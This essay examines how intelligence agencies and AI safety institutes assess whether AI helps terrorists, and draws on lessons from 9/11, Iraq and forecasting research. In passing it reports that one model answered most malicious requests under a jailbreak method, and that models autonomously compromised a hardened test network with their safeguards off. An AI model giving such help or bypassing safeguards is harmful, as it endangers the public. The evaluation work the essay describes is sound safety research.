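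The disadvantage of an agreed text is that it can hide disagreement behind wording that everyone can accept. If AISI's biologists doubt that a beginner could use a model's advice and MI5's investigators are sure that one could, a minister should hear both opinions. AITAC could give one overall judgement and record who dissented and why. Recording dissent would be especially important because MI5 hosts the centre and is blamed for attacks it misses.

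AITAC is MI5's third centre of this kind, after its units on terrorism and on threats from states. The terrorism unit, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, was set up in 2003 and sets the threat level for international terrorism without needing ministers' approval. The levels are vague, but they show the public when the unit's assessment has changed. A regular public statement from AITAC would show when its assessment of AI has changed.

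### What MI5 has caught terrorists doing

McCallum said that drones with AI add "a new twist" to the threat. He also said that MI5 has caught terrorists trying to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods with AI. A year earlier, in his October 2025 speech, he described them using it for propaganda and to study targets (Insurance Journal, 2025), so the claim about attack methods is new. Suspects may have started asking AI for more dangerous help, MI5 may have begun to search phones more thoroughly for such requests, or McCallum may have chosen a broader phrase. Nobody outside MI5 can tell which without the number of cases in each year.

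MI5 published no cases, totals or dates to support the claim, but it gave figures for other threats in the same speech. McCallum said that operations connected to Iran had led to more than 50 arrests in Britain, and that the number of MI5's cases involving hostile states had quadrupled in ten years. A total of this kind doesn't expose an informant. A total for AI would be harder to define, because many suspects will have used a chatbot for something, but MI5 could limit the count to cases in which a suspect asked a chatbot for help with an attack.

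McCallum cited his own experience instead. He said he had received reports of "untold thousands of threats" in 30 years at MI5, and described himself as "not easy to alarm". This deserves some weight, since anyone who has read that many reports has seen most of them come to nothing. But such experience is most useful for judging whether a suspect is serious. It is little help in judging whether a chatbot can teach laboratory work. Even virologists did badly when they tried to predict the result of Active Site's trial on that subject.

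His warning about less skilled attackers was also conditional. As CNN reports it, they may gain capability if governments fail to put effective "guardrails" around the technology, so the warning is partly an argument for such guardrails.

### The doubts of outside experts

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, thinks states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate concern. Constantin quotes her telling the Guardian that people still need expertise and that AI "amplifies" what they already have. Know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain large barriers.

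Lentzos and McCallum disagree mainly about who benefits from AI. Active Site's trial supports Lentzos, because beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than those without it. Anthropic's judgement that its strongest model could help rich and well-staffed organisations also supports Lentzos. McCallum gets some support from AISI's finding that non-experts with AI were far more likely to write a workable protocol, although an attacker would need more than a protocol.

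The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI enabled biological threats* says that AI may lower the barrier at some stages of making a biological weapon but not at others. How much it helps depends on who is using it, what they can already do and their "absorptive capacity", or ability to put new knowledge to use. Many assessments have concentrated on the design stage, but a designer still has to test the result repeatedly in the real world. An official who says that AI "changes the stakes" could therefore be asked which stages it makes easier, and for whom.

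The strongest point on McCallum's side comes from Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which argues that the people who want to kill on a large scale are rarely the ones with the skill to make a biological weapon. Widely available AI could give more of them that skill. The article adds that warnings of catastrophe rest on limited evidence. Both points can be true, because a small overlap between motive and skill would explain both why there have been so few attacks and why a modest gain in skill might matter.

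None of these critics has seen MI5's files. But McCallum said that the biological danger had not materialised, so the files presumably contain no successful case, and at most evidence of interest, attempts or test results. Secrecy is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears, because outside experts know a good deal about what an attempt needs to succeed.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026), by Farah Pandith and Ezra Hess, praises the speech's emphasis on a response from the whole of society, but says the speech "only scratched the surface" of the more ordinary threat from echo chambers that algorithms create online.

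### The American testers

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is the American counterpart of AISI and leads the US government's unclassified tests. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department renamed it and told it to concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

CAISI's engineers know how to run and question a model, but few of them know how weapons work. In November 2024 the institute therefore set up an interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its founding members came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. The Energy Department brought in its national laboratories, whose staff include weapons scientists. Like AITAC, TRAINS brings together experts on models and threats, but its work starts with weapons,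 whereas MI5 starts with suspects.

Government testers get access to models through agreements with the companies. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to their major new models before and after release. That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports covering biology and hacking. The reports gave scores, compared the models with earlier ones and explained the limits of the tests, which shows that officials can publish a good deal about dangerous subjects without releasing the test questions. CAISI signed further agreements in May 2026.

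An executive order in June 2026 led to a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The framework excludes open-weight models. One practical argument for excluding them is that officials can download and test these models without permission once they are public. CAISI did so in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's best-protected model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

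A test after release comes too late to change an open-weight model, because its developer can't recall the copies. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, which the framework omits. The chance that foreign developers would have refused to take part doesn't justify leaving out American ones.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before there are settled standards to check against. Private auditors also lack access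 to secret intelligence unless the government gives it to them. Without it, they can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but not whether its tests reflect what real attackers are trying to do.

### When the company may not know the answer

Much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is secret by law, so an AI company testing whether its model could help someone build one may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. The company can't hire a few professors to write an exam, as it might in biology, because the people who know the answers are not allowed to reveal them. Government officials can't type their questions into the public product either, because the questions may be classified and the company keeps records of what users type.

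Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, began working in 2024 on how to check a model's answers against nuclear secrets. Wired reported in October 2025 that Anthropic had placed a version of Claude in a top-secret computer environment, where NNSA staff could question it. The officials could compare its answers with what they knew and tell the company in general terms what to worry about, without handing over the secrets.

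The NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups. It tested the classifier on artificial conversations so that it did not have to hand over customers' conversations. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier had sorted 96 percent of the artificial conversations correctly in preliminary tests and was already running on some of Claude's traffic.

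A figure like 96 percent is easy to misread because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company handles 10 million conversations a day and that 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95 of the 100 but also flags one in every thousand harmless conversations would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, or more than 100 for each real one. Staff would need a second check before they could act on an alarm. A small test can't rule out a false-alarm rate this high. If a classifier raised no false alarms on 150 harmless conversations, its true rate could still be as high as 2 percent.

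Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a more basic objection in the Wired article. If Claude had never been trained on sensitive nuclear material, a poor performance might show only that it lacked the knowledge, not that the officials had asked the right questions. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the safeguards would work on a model with more knowledge. It is a weaker criticism of the narrower finding on whether a particular version of Claude had dangerous knowledge. The NNSA was best placed to establish that, but the public hasn't seen its finding.

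The method would fit terrorism less well. Governments control much of the world's detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons, but most of biology is in open journals, and company scientists can judge many of the answers themselves. Security agencies know things that companies don't about how plotters behave, such as what they ask, where they get stuck and which mistakes give them away. MI5 could make a list of warning signs, as the NNSA did, drawing on closed cases. Companies could then test whether their filters detect those signs without learning whose case each one came from.

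### A claim that AISI confirmed in public

OpenAI gave its models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its highest danger rating for hacking, "Critical". On December 1, 2026, AISI published results that, in its view, support the rating. Its article, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, describes tests on a cyber range, a practice network that imitates a company's computers. Both models took over the network without human help in every run that AISI completed.

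AISI had hardened this network and had not planted a way in, so both models had to do original security research to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat one of AISI's ranges as recently as April, and that network was small and weakly defended. A successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168.

AISI also disclosed conditions that made the task easier. It tested the models with their safeguards off, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. Nobody was defending the network, and a company with an alert security team might have noticed the intruder. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though AISI's decision to report it is a good reason to trust the rest of the account.

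Success in "every completed run" also leaves some uncertainty about the true success rate, depending on the number of runs. Ten successes in ten attempts, for instance, would be compatible with a true rate of about 75 percent. That hardly affects the main conclusion, because an attacker who can try again for $168 doesn't need to succeed every time.

This is strong evidence that the models can do what OpenAI said they could. It is weaker evidence about terrorism, because AISI did not test whether terrorists could use the models, and someone would first have to obtain a version without safeguards. With that version, a person with little money could attempt an attack that until recently required a skilled team, which would be new for that kind of actor. AISI told the public this without describing any step of the attack.

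### What a similar report on terrorism could contain

AISI's biology results from December 2025 are closer to the subject. According to EconoTimes, models beat AISI's expert benchmark on open-ended questions, but the results came with a caution that performance in controlled tests may not carry over to real work. Like the cyber results, they cover only what models can do. A report on terrorism would have to combine such tests with real cases, and AITAC appears well placed to write one.

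It could do so without repeating anyone's conversation with a chatbot. The table sets out what it might publish about investigations that have ended.

| Question | AITAC could publish | AITAC would withhold |
|---|---|---|
| How often do plotters use AI? | The number of closed cases involving AI, and the total number of closed cases | Names, places and how MI5 found the suspects |
| Did it help them? | How many times AI was merely present, helpful or necessary, and how analysts decided | The suspects' questions and the answers |
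| Compared with what? | Whether testers looked for the same help without AI, and how often they found it | What the testers searched for |
| Who were the plotters? | Broad types, such as lone individuals, small cells and organisations | Anything that identifies a person |
| What did they use? | The share who used commercial services, open-weight models or copies without safeguards | Weaknesses in particular safeguards |

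Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AITAC reviewed 40 closed cases and judged AI to have been present in 29, helpful in 10 and necessary in 1. The public would learn that most of the concern is about efficiency, but that at least one case is worth worrying about. If the figures in the next report were 20, 15 and 5, the warning would be much stronger. An attacker would learn nothing practical from either set of figures.

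MI5 could reasonably object to publishing these figures. If a category contains only one or two cases, a journalist might identify them. Publicity can also prejudice a trial, although waiting until cases close removes most of that risk. The figures might encourage terrorists to use AI if they showed that it worked. That would tempt MI5 to publish only in reassuring years, but any silence would then suggest an alarming year. MI5 could avoid this by committing in advance to a publication date each year and combining categories when the numbers are very small.

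Better records may eventually come from companies as well. The day before McCallum's speech, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The announcement is mainly about cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. If reporting also covered users who came close to getting dangerous help, officials would learn of cases that the police never see, because no crime followed.

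### Congress, and a gap in the testing

A US bill, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess the threat from terrorist groups that use generative AI every year for five years. Congressman August Pfluger introduced it in February 2025, and the House of Representatives passed it late that year. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

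The bill's main strength is that it requires a report every year, so officials couldn't report only when they are alarmed, and readers could compare one year with the next. Its weakness is that officials could comply by listing incidents, much as researchers already do. To be more useful, the assessments would have to estimate what AI added in each case.

The House Intelligence Committee published a report for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. Its members can question the intelligence agencies in secret, so they can compare a public warning with the files behind it. Such a committee's conclusions are more reliable if its members examined the evidence themselves than if they only heard officials summarise it, and the committee can disclose which they did without revealing secrets.

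GNET, the research network on extremism and technology, pointed out in August 2026 that evaluators assess whether AI increases the risk from CBRN weapons, but not terrorist use of AI as such. The criticism fits what governments have published. AISI and CAISI have reported on biology and hacking, and the uplift trials have mostly concerned biology. Known plotters, however, have mainly used AI to study targets, write propaganda and ask about ordinary weapons.

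There is a case for the present priorities, because a biological attack could kill far more people than a stabbing or a car bomb, so a small improvement in an attacker's chances could matter more. CBRN tests also have fairly clear right and wrong answers, while testers would find it harder to score help with recruitment or reconnaissance. But officials who follow this reasoning can end up with hardly any measurements of attacks that have happened, while their best measurements are of attacks that have not. Terrorists' everyday use of AI is also easier to study, because there are real cases.

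AITAC, announced two months after GNET's criticism, could close part of the gap in Britain because it starts from threats rather than a list of weapons, but only if it also examines the ordinary cases. McCallum's emphasis on biological weapons suggests that they will compete with those cases for AITAC's attention.

### Who lets the testers in, and who checks them

Official testers depend on the companies they test. AISI started without any legal power to demand a model, and the American agreements are voluntary. At a conference in Qatar on December 5, 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called on AI developers to permit outside testing, according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons*. She added that no country could manage the risks alone because a model released in one place can create dangers elsewhere.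 Her public appeal suggests that some important developers had not yet agreed to outside testing.

What officials can learn about a model depends on the access the company gives them. With the ordinary product, they can learn what a customer would get. They need a version without safeguards to learn the most the model can do, and the company's records to learn what users have tried. A company that provides only the ordinary product can truthfully announce that the government tested its model, though the testers may have learned little about its dangers. Official reports should therefore state what kind of access the testers had, how long they had it, and whether the company could change the report's text.

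Like METR, official testers could lose access if they embarrass a company. But a company that shuts out the government may lose public contracts and attract the regulation it hoped to avoid. These risks probably encourage cooperation while relations are good, but they don't protect the public if relations worsen.

The British government has not ruled out compelling AI companies by law, and in the Cabinet Office announcement Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The same announcement confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models after work with developers and the American government. The government also wants to support AI verification, a young field that develops ways to check companies' claims about how they built and tested their systems. At present, officials often have to take a company's word that the model it released is the one they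 tested. If the field succeeds, they might be able to confirm claims like this.

The bodies that make these assessments also need oversight. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of both houses of parliament, oversees MI5 and can read secret material, though the prime minister can keep sensitive passages out of its published reports. In May 2025 the committee complained that it had too few staff and that the Cabinet Office controlled its resources, even though the committee oversees some of that office's work. AISI answers questions from ordinary parliamentary committees, which don't usually see intelligence. A centre that combines MI5's sources with AISI's tests could end up with no single committee that both sees the intelligence and understands the models.

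One remedy would be to let one outsider see both. Jonathan Hall, the reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, already sees secret material in that role and has been willing to call official and public fears overblown. Each year, he or a successor could read a sample of AITAC's assessments with a technical adviser and report how often the evidence supported the conclusion. In the United States, congressional committees and the departments' inspectors general could do similar work, as could GAO, which has shown that it can run its own tests. Without publishing a method, any of them could tell the public whether a warning had been stronger or weaker than the evidence for it.

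## How analysts weigh secret evidence, and how they have erred

An outsider can't judge whether a warning overstated the evidence without knowing how strong the warning was. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all agreed on the sentence.

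Agencies now try to prevent this by giving each phrase a fixed range. The American rule is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British equivalent, the probability yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The UK government says military intelligence analysts developed the first version in the early 2000s.

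| American terms | Chance | British term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
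| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

Ordinary readers are most likely to misread "realistic possibility", which suggests a small chance but means nearly even odds. When Kempkey and colleagues wrote that AI help with planning had a "realistic possibility" of making attacks more severe, they meant a 40 to 50 percent chance that severity would rise by any amount.

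The lowest British band, "remote chance", includes both one in 20 and one in a million, which is a problem when assessing possible catastrophes. If a safeguard is worth its price only when the chance of an attack is above 1 percent, a minister who hears only that the chance is "remote" can't know whether to buy it. British analysts avoid exact figures because most of their judgements do not rest on numerical data, and "55 percent" would look more precise than it is. That is sensible for common events, but for rare ones an analyst could still say "nearer one in 100 than one in 10,000" without pretending to much precision.

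Dhami (2018) found that analysts use a wide variety of phrases for uncertainty, leave out some of those on the official lists, and may use other listed phrases in a different sense. Readers also have trouble interpreting such phrases. In research on climate reports, David Budescu and colleagues found that people came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase than when it appeared only in a table elsewhere.

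### Why confidence is separate

How likely an event is and how confident analysts are in that estimate are separate questions, and confidence depends on the evidence behind the estimate. Suppose you have tossed your own coin a thousand times and got about 500 heads, and a stranger then hands you another coin. You might put the chance of heads at 50 percent for both, but if each then landed heads ten times in a row, you would begin to doubt the stranger's coin and probably not your own.

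British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. They consider how good the information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. AI is both complex and changeable. An agency could have excellent sources on what a group did with chatbots last year, but its forecast for next year could still warrant only moderate confidence because the group will have better chatbots.

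ODNI does not let analysts put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack". "Low confidence" means that the estimate could change a lot, in either direction, when better evidence arrives, but a reader may take it to mean that the danger is small.

### Reading two public sentences

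In a 2021 forecast looking ahead to 2040, the US government's National Intelligence Council judged that advances including AI "may offer opportunities for terrorists to conduct high-profile attacks" (quoted in HSToday's *AI, Augmented Reality Could Allow Terrorists to Wage More ‘Spectacular’ Attacks*).

"May" is not on the American list, and the sentence would be true whether the chance was 2 percent or 90 percent. It gives no confidence level and no comparison with what terrorists could do without AI. The council was more definite when it wrote that global jihadist groups "are likely to be" the largest and most persistent transnational terrorist threat, which means a chance of 55 to 80 percent on the American scale. Readers who see the two sentences together may give them equal weight. In a 1960s CIA survey, analysts most often said that "may" conveyed odds of 50 percent.

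The other sentence comes from CNN, which summed up the MI5 chief's October speech as a warning that threats from states and terrorists "could be supercharged by artificial intelligence". It doesn't give a probability either, or say how much the threats could grow. It also gives no date, so no future event would show that it was wrong. Journalists and spy chiefs making speeches don't have to follow the yardstick, but British analysts writing an assessment are told to avoid saying that something "might happen", because such terms "imply a judgement without being clear what it is".

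An agency could publish a usable judgement while revealing little. An invented example might read: "It is highly unlikely that a person without scientific training will use AI to make a working biological weapon by the end of 2028. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because few trials have tested the newest models." This names an actor, an outcome and a date, and readers can tell that more trials of the newest models could change the analyst's mind.

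In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls an attack by a lone offender based in the United States the "most likely" kind of terrorist attack there. This means that such an attack is more likely than one by an organised group, but it could still be improbable.

### How far one announcement should move you

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and the company that made it then announces that it does. Suppose also that companies make such announcements 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 20 percent of the time when it isn't, though these rates are invented. The easiest way to work out the new probability is to imagine 1,000 models like this one.

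| | Danger is real | Danger is not real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The company announces a danger | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| An independent test agrees | 72 | 18 | 80% |

The announcement triples the probability the official assigns to the danger, but only to about 31 percent. So many more models lack the ability than have it that even a modest rate of false alarms produces 180 false announcements for every 80 true ones. An independent laboratory that gets the right answer nine times in ten then tests the model and agrees. Such a laboratory would confirm 72 of the 80 true announcements and 18 of the 180 false ones, so the probability rises to 80 percent. If the laboratory had disagreed, the probability would have dropped to about 5 percent.

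Suppose a second government agency then reads the company's file and agrees with it. Its agreement adds almost no evidence, because it relies on the same test, including any faults in it. The agency may catch an arithmetic error, but otherwise it would be expected to agree whether or not the danger was real. An official who treated its agreement as new evidence, as strong as the announcement, would raise their estimate from 31 percent to 64 percent with almost no justification. The same applies when ten newspapers report one briefing.

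A laboratory can also be less independent than it looks. If its staff use questions the company wrote, or a version of the model it prepared, they may repeat the company's mistakes. Before counting a second opinion, it is worth checking what the second group saw that the first had not.

In this example, suspicion of marketing should reduce only the weight the official gives to the company's announcement. If companies announced a danger in 60 percent of the cases where none existed, because alarm was good for business, the announcement would raise the official's belief only from 10 to 13 percent, but the independent test would be as useful as before.

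People who start with different estimates will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. An official who started at 1 percent would reach only 27 percent after the same announcement and the same test. Their disagreement is rational, but each person should be able to explain their starting figure, ideally by citing how often past warnings of this kind proved right.

### The attacks of September 11

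Analysts can miss a real threat or report one that doesn't exist. The American agencies did both within about a year.

In the spring and summer before the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people in 2001, senior officials received a stream of classified CIA warnings that al-Qaeda was planning something large, possibly inside the United States. They discounted the warnings because they thought the serious threats came from states such as Iraq. The "failure of imagination" that the official inquiry described is only part of the explanation, because the inquiry also found failures of policy, capability and management. For example, the CIA did not pass information about two of the future hijackers to the FBI in time, a problem that more imaginative analysts would not have solved.

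*The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) draws almost the opposite lesson from this history. It argues that dramatic stories about technological doom helped distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that officials are repeating the mistake with AI. One of its examples is the House Intelligence Committee's anniversary review, which warned of "Black Swan" risks from AI. This account fits the record of officials who focused on the wrong threats, but it is hard to prove that the stories caused this, because the officials might have neglected al-Qaeda anyway.

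### The estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged in a classified estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no significant stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The war and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members.

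The Senate Intelligence Committee reported on the failure in 2004, and a presidential commission did so in 2005. They found that analysts had reasonably assumed Iraq still had such weapons, because it had once had them and had lied about them, but had then stopped treating this as an assumption. When inspectors found nothing, analysts took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well. Analysts also based new judgements on older ones without repeating the doubts attached to them, and so came to treat earlier guesses as facts.

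Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons rested on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. American intelligence circulated almost 100 reports based on his story, which he had made up. A reader who counted the reports would have felt very sure, for the same reason that the official in the example felt surer after a second agency read the company's file.

The estimate did contain doubts. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The agencies also had low confidence in their view of whether Saddam Hussein would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda, the possibility that frightened people most. But they did not explain what their confidence levels meant. According to the Senate committee, the public version omitted phrases such as "we judge" and did not identify the agencies that disagreed. This made it sound more certain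 than the classified version.

People still disagree about whether politicians pressed the analysts. The commission found no evidence that pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, but it had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence. In 2008 the Senate committee concluded that administration statements suggesting a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda went beyond what the agencies believed.

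Congress responded in 2004 with a law that required reviewers to check whether analysts properly expressed their uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. The directive now tells analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including each source's access and possible motives, and to separate information from assumptions. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also ask analysts to separate the two, and to understand how a failed assumption would affect a judgement.

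An assessment of AI could go wrong in the way the Iraq estimate did. An analyst who assumes that a very capable model must be very useful to terrorists will treat every suspect with a chatbot on his phone as confirmation. If few suspects have one, the same analyst can conclude that terrorists are hiding their use of AI, and then no evidence could count against the assumption.

### The attacks that did not come

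After September 11, many officials and experts expected terrorists to use weapons of mass destruction next. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit. Osama bin Laden told a journalist that he had nuclear weapons, which was almost certainly untrue. Letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn and seemed to show that such attacks had begun, but the FBI eventually concluded that an American government scientist with access to secure laboratories had sent them.

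Some of the predictions were specific enough to check. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey in which experts, on average, put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at about 29 percent. In December 2008 a commission set up by Congress wrote that, without urgent action, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013.

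Terrorists did use chemical weapons in those years, but crude ones. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off chemical bombs in 2006 and 2007, and the CIA officer who led operations against the network recalled that the explosions, not the chemical, had killed people. The Islamic State later had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's, yet it produced only low-grade chemical weapons. So whether the commission was wrong depends partly on what counts as mass destruction, which is a good reason to define the outcome before predicting it.

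The forecasters could have started from the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, whose 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. That case suggested that even a rich group would find such weapons difficult. By comparison, a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016.

The forecasters should not be judged too harshly. A 29 percent forecast is not refuted when the event fails to happen, because it also gave a 71 percent chance of that outcome. Years of military and police pressure may also have stopped groups that would otherwise have succeeded. Still, experts as a group expected more than happened, and readers of today's warnings should allow for that.

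One reason to take the current warnings seriously is that AI may supply skills that terrorist groups have lacked, though only trials can test whether it does. This is a better argument than trusting the warnings because they come from leaders of the AI industry and not from politicians, as some people do. That argument is weak because companies have interests too.

### When imagined attacks justify real powers

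Some security scholars object to basing policy on imagined disasters at all. Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster, among others, have argued that counterterrorism shifted after 2001 from responding to violence towards managing risks that had not yet appeared. Governments can then cite an imagined future to justify surveillance or exceptional legal powers today, and nobody can disprove that future because it hasn't happened.

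A recent extension of this argument criticizes two United Nations reports from 2021, one on how terrorists might use AI and the other on how police in South and South-East Asia could use AI against terrorists online. According to this criticism, the reports describe AI as unavoidable and already part of daily life but give few details of its actual effects. They present terrorists' use of AI as a looming threat, although they say it remains to be seen whether AI is the future of terrorism. This makes AI-driven counterterrorism look necessary. Because the reports come from expert bodies and have a technical tone, readers may not notice the political choices in them about who counts as a threat and who may watch whom.

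The critics explain well how a warning can gain influence without new evidence. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, make much the same complaint in plainer terms. But a study of how officials write about a danger can't show whether the danger is real, and a warning that serves its author's interests and rests on thin evidence can still turn out to be right. The UN reports also came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and plotters have since used AI in dozens of public cases.

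The usual reply to the critics is that governments can't wait for proof when the first incident could be a catastrophe. They can learn about car bombs or online fraud from early, smaller incidents, but if the first successful AI-assisted biological attack started an epidemic, the proof would come too late to help. This argument is sound within limits, but it could be made about any imaginable disaster, and the same kind of argument was used to justify invading Iraq.

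One way to keep imagined disasters from getting too much weight is to have different people invent them and price them. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. In his earlier paper on "dark speculation", Carpenter (2025) recommends keeping the storytellers independent of the underwriters and having them examine several kinds of risk side by side, so that vivid stories compete for the same money. He accepts that deep uncertainty would remain.

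It also helps to match government powers to the strength of the evidence. An imagined attack may justify a measure that imposes little burden and can be reversed, but it is a much weaker reason for a permanent surveillance law. If the attack never comes, supporters can credit the law, and nobody can prove them wrong. If the law has an expiry date, they have to make the case again with newer evidence.

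### Competing hypotheses and assigned dissent

Agencies have adopted several techniques to stop analysts from settling on an answer too early. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. Analysts list every plausible explanation, check each piece of evidence against each explanation, and look for the explanation with the least evidence against it.

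Suppose police find that an amateur planned an attack unusually well. He may have learned from a chatbot, from a trainer abroad or from earlier experience. Most people his age have a chatbot on their phone, so finding one on his does little to help the police choose between these explanations. Records showing that he never travelled or spoke to anyone abroad make the trainer a less likely explanation. Police who set out only to confirm the chatbot theory might have found the chatbot and never checked those records.

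The technique is logical, but the evidence that it works is poor. David Mandel and colleagues tested it in 2018 on British intelligence analysts. Analysts trained in it were better at judging how useful information was, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate than those of colleagues who used no special method. Adjusting each analyst's estimates so that they added up to 100 percent, and then averaging across analysts, cut the error by about 60 percent. Averaging works best when people make their estimates separately, because they are then less likely to share the same errors.

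Assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view guarantees that a meeting hears an objection, but colleagues know that the objector is playing a part. In experiments published by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in 2001, people who faced a real dissenter thought more originally than people who faced an appointed devil's advocate. Real dissent can fail too. The State Department's analysts were right about Iraq's nuclear programme, but their dissent did not change the decision.

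Real dissenters also need protection. ODNI has an ombudsman who hears analysts' complaints about political pressure, and the rules call for agencies to tell the officials who read their work about significant disagreements. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that American analysts are learning from firings and lost security clearances that they must stay silent to keep their jobs. If that is right, agreement among all the agencies on an assessment of AI is weaker evidence than it would be if analysts felt free to object.

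### Pre-mortems and scored forecasts

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by a Harvard Kennedy School group, used this method in October 2026 to look for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could lead to such an attack. It includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the aim was to help prevent the attack or, failing that, to speed up informed discussion afterwards to prevent another.

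Casper also expects that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. But after an attack with a closed model, almost everyone would call its safeguards poor because they had failed. The prediction can therefore be tested only if the definition of "poor" doesn't depend on the outcome.

There is some evidence that pre-mortems reduce overconfidence. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins, students who did a pre-mortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than students who used other methods, such as listing its pros and cons. But lower confidence does not necessarily make a judgment more accurate, and imagining an attack may make it seem more likely. In a 1978 study, John Carroll found that people who imagined a particular candidate winning an election then rated that result as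 more probable. Pre-mortems are therefore useful for finding weaknesses in safeguards but unreliable for estimating the odds of an attack.

The technique with the best evidence behind it is to write down probabilities and check them later. Analysts have to give a number, because a forecast that something "could" happen can't be scored. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An analyst who gives an event a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

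Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked more than 1,500 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found them very accurate, though the analysts were slightly underconfident. In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence funded from 2011, about an hour of training improved volunteers' accuracy by roughly a tenth. These results suggest that analysts can make good predictions and that the failure over Iraq was not typical of all intelligence work.

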